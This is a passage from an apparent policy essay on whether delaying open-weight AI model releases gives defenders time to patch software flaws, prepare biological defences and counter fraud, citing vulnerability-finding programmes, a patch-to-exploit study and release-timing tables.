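| 6 months | 4 months | 2 months to spare |
| 2 months | 4 months | 2 months of exposure |
| 6 months | 18 months | 12 months of exposure |
| 6 months | No repair possible | Exposure from the sixth month on |

In the early-release case, systems are exposed for half a month on average if defenders repair them at a steady rate. Half are safe by the time the open model appears, and the others remain exposed for one month on average. Defenders can reduce the damage further by repairing systems in hospitals and power stations first.

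A rule preventing the early release could be temporary. Four extra months would protect everything in this example, and the developer could then publish. A ten-year ban would add very little protection against these particular flaws, but it would deprive many people of a useful model.

Anthropic tried something like this with Mythos Preview. According to Fasano and colleagues, selected defenders in its Project Glasswing used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a similar model. But someone still has to write a fix for each flaw, and then every owner of the software has to install it.

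### Which harms defenders can patch

Fixes work best for software that updates itself, such as phones and browsers, but even then, publishing a fix can help attackers. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, studied the time between when Mozilla publishes a fix for Firefox and when an update delivers it to users. The model GLM-5.3 used the published fixes to identify the flaws and build working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox. With about $1,000 of computing power, it produced an attack that could steal passwords from anyone who opened a malicious web page.

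This complicates the example, because defenders who finish all their repairs in four months will find new flaws in the fifth. Once attackers have a capable open model, they can use each published fix to attack users who have not yet received it. Mozilla could narrow the gap by delivering fixes sooner, but a hospital cannot restart a scanner for every new fix. Some factory machines run for decades on software whose maker has gone out of business.

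A wave of serious flaws in October 2026 strained this kind of defence. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) calls it the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. He cites a report that emergency security teams were overstretched, but takes their efforts as a sign that the system was working. He expects the number of newly found flaws to keep rising for a long time before levelling off.

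Open models also help defenders. A volunteer who maintains a small piece of widely used software may have no access to a restricted model like Mythos, but can download GLM-5.3 and use it to look for flaws before an attacker does. A hospital can run it without sending private data to another company. Open models are also cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI put the cost per task at $15.17 for Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2, at the developers' advertised prices. But attackers get the same model on the same day, and they need only one unrepaired flaw.

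Most of the defence against a biological weapon has to be in place before the attack. The first Covid-19 vaccines were approved about eleven months after the virus's genome was published, and most of the world waited longer for a dose. If a model helped someone create a new virus, a six-month lag would be far too short, because defenders could not start on a vaccine until they knew which virus to expect. They could still screen DNA orders, improve ventilation and stockpile masks. These measures work against many viruses, but all of them take years to put in place worldwide.

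Fraud is different again, because the weakness is in people's judgement. Banks can delay suspicious payments and warn customers, but no software update will stop a grandfather from trusting a convincing imitation of his grandson's voice. Models that can produce such imitations are already public, so a new rule on releases would make little difference.

### When coverage is worth having

Coverage can prevent harm outright if capable states hold back a model until defenders have finished their work. For a flaw in software that updates itself, this could take a few months. The rule has to be in force before the first release, and governments need to test models early enough to know which ones to hold back.

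If no good defence exists, coverage only postpones the danger, because more countries will be able to train an equally capable model each year and one of them will probably publish it eventually. The delay can still be very valuable. If a public model added a 1% chance of a catastrophic pandemic each year, keeping it private for ten years would avoid nearly a 10% chance of one, and governments could use that time to build the defences they lack.

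Universal coverage does nothing about models that people have already downloaded or abilities cheap enough for thousands of groups to develop. A rule against publishing weights also cannot stop a thief from copying a closed model's weights and posting them online, so the rule would have to require developers to secure their weights.
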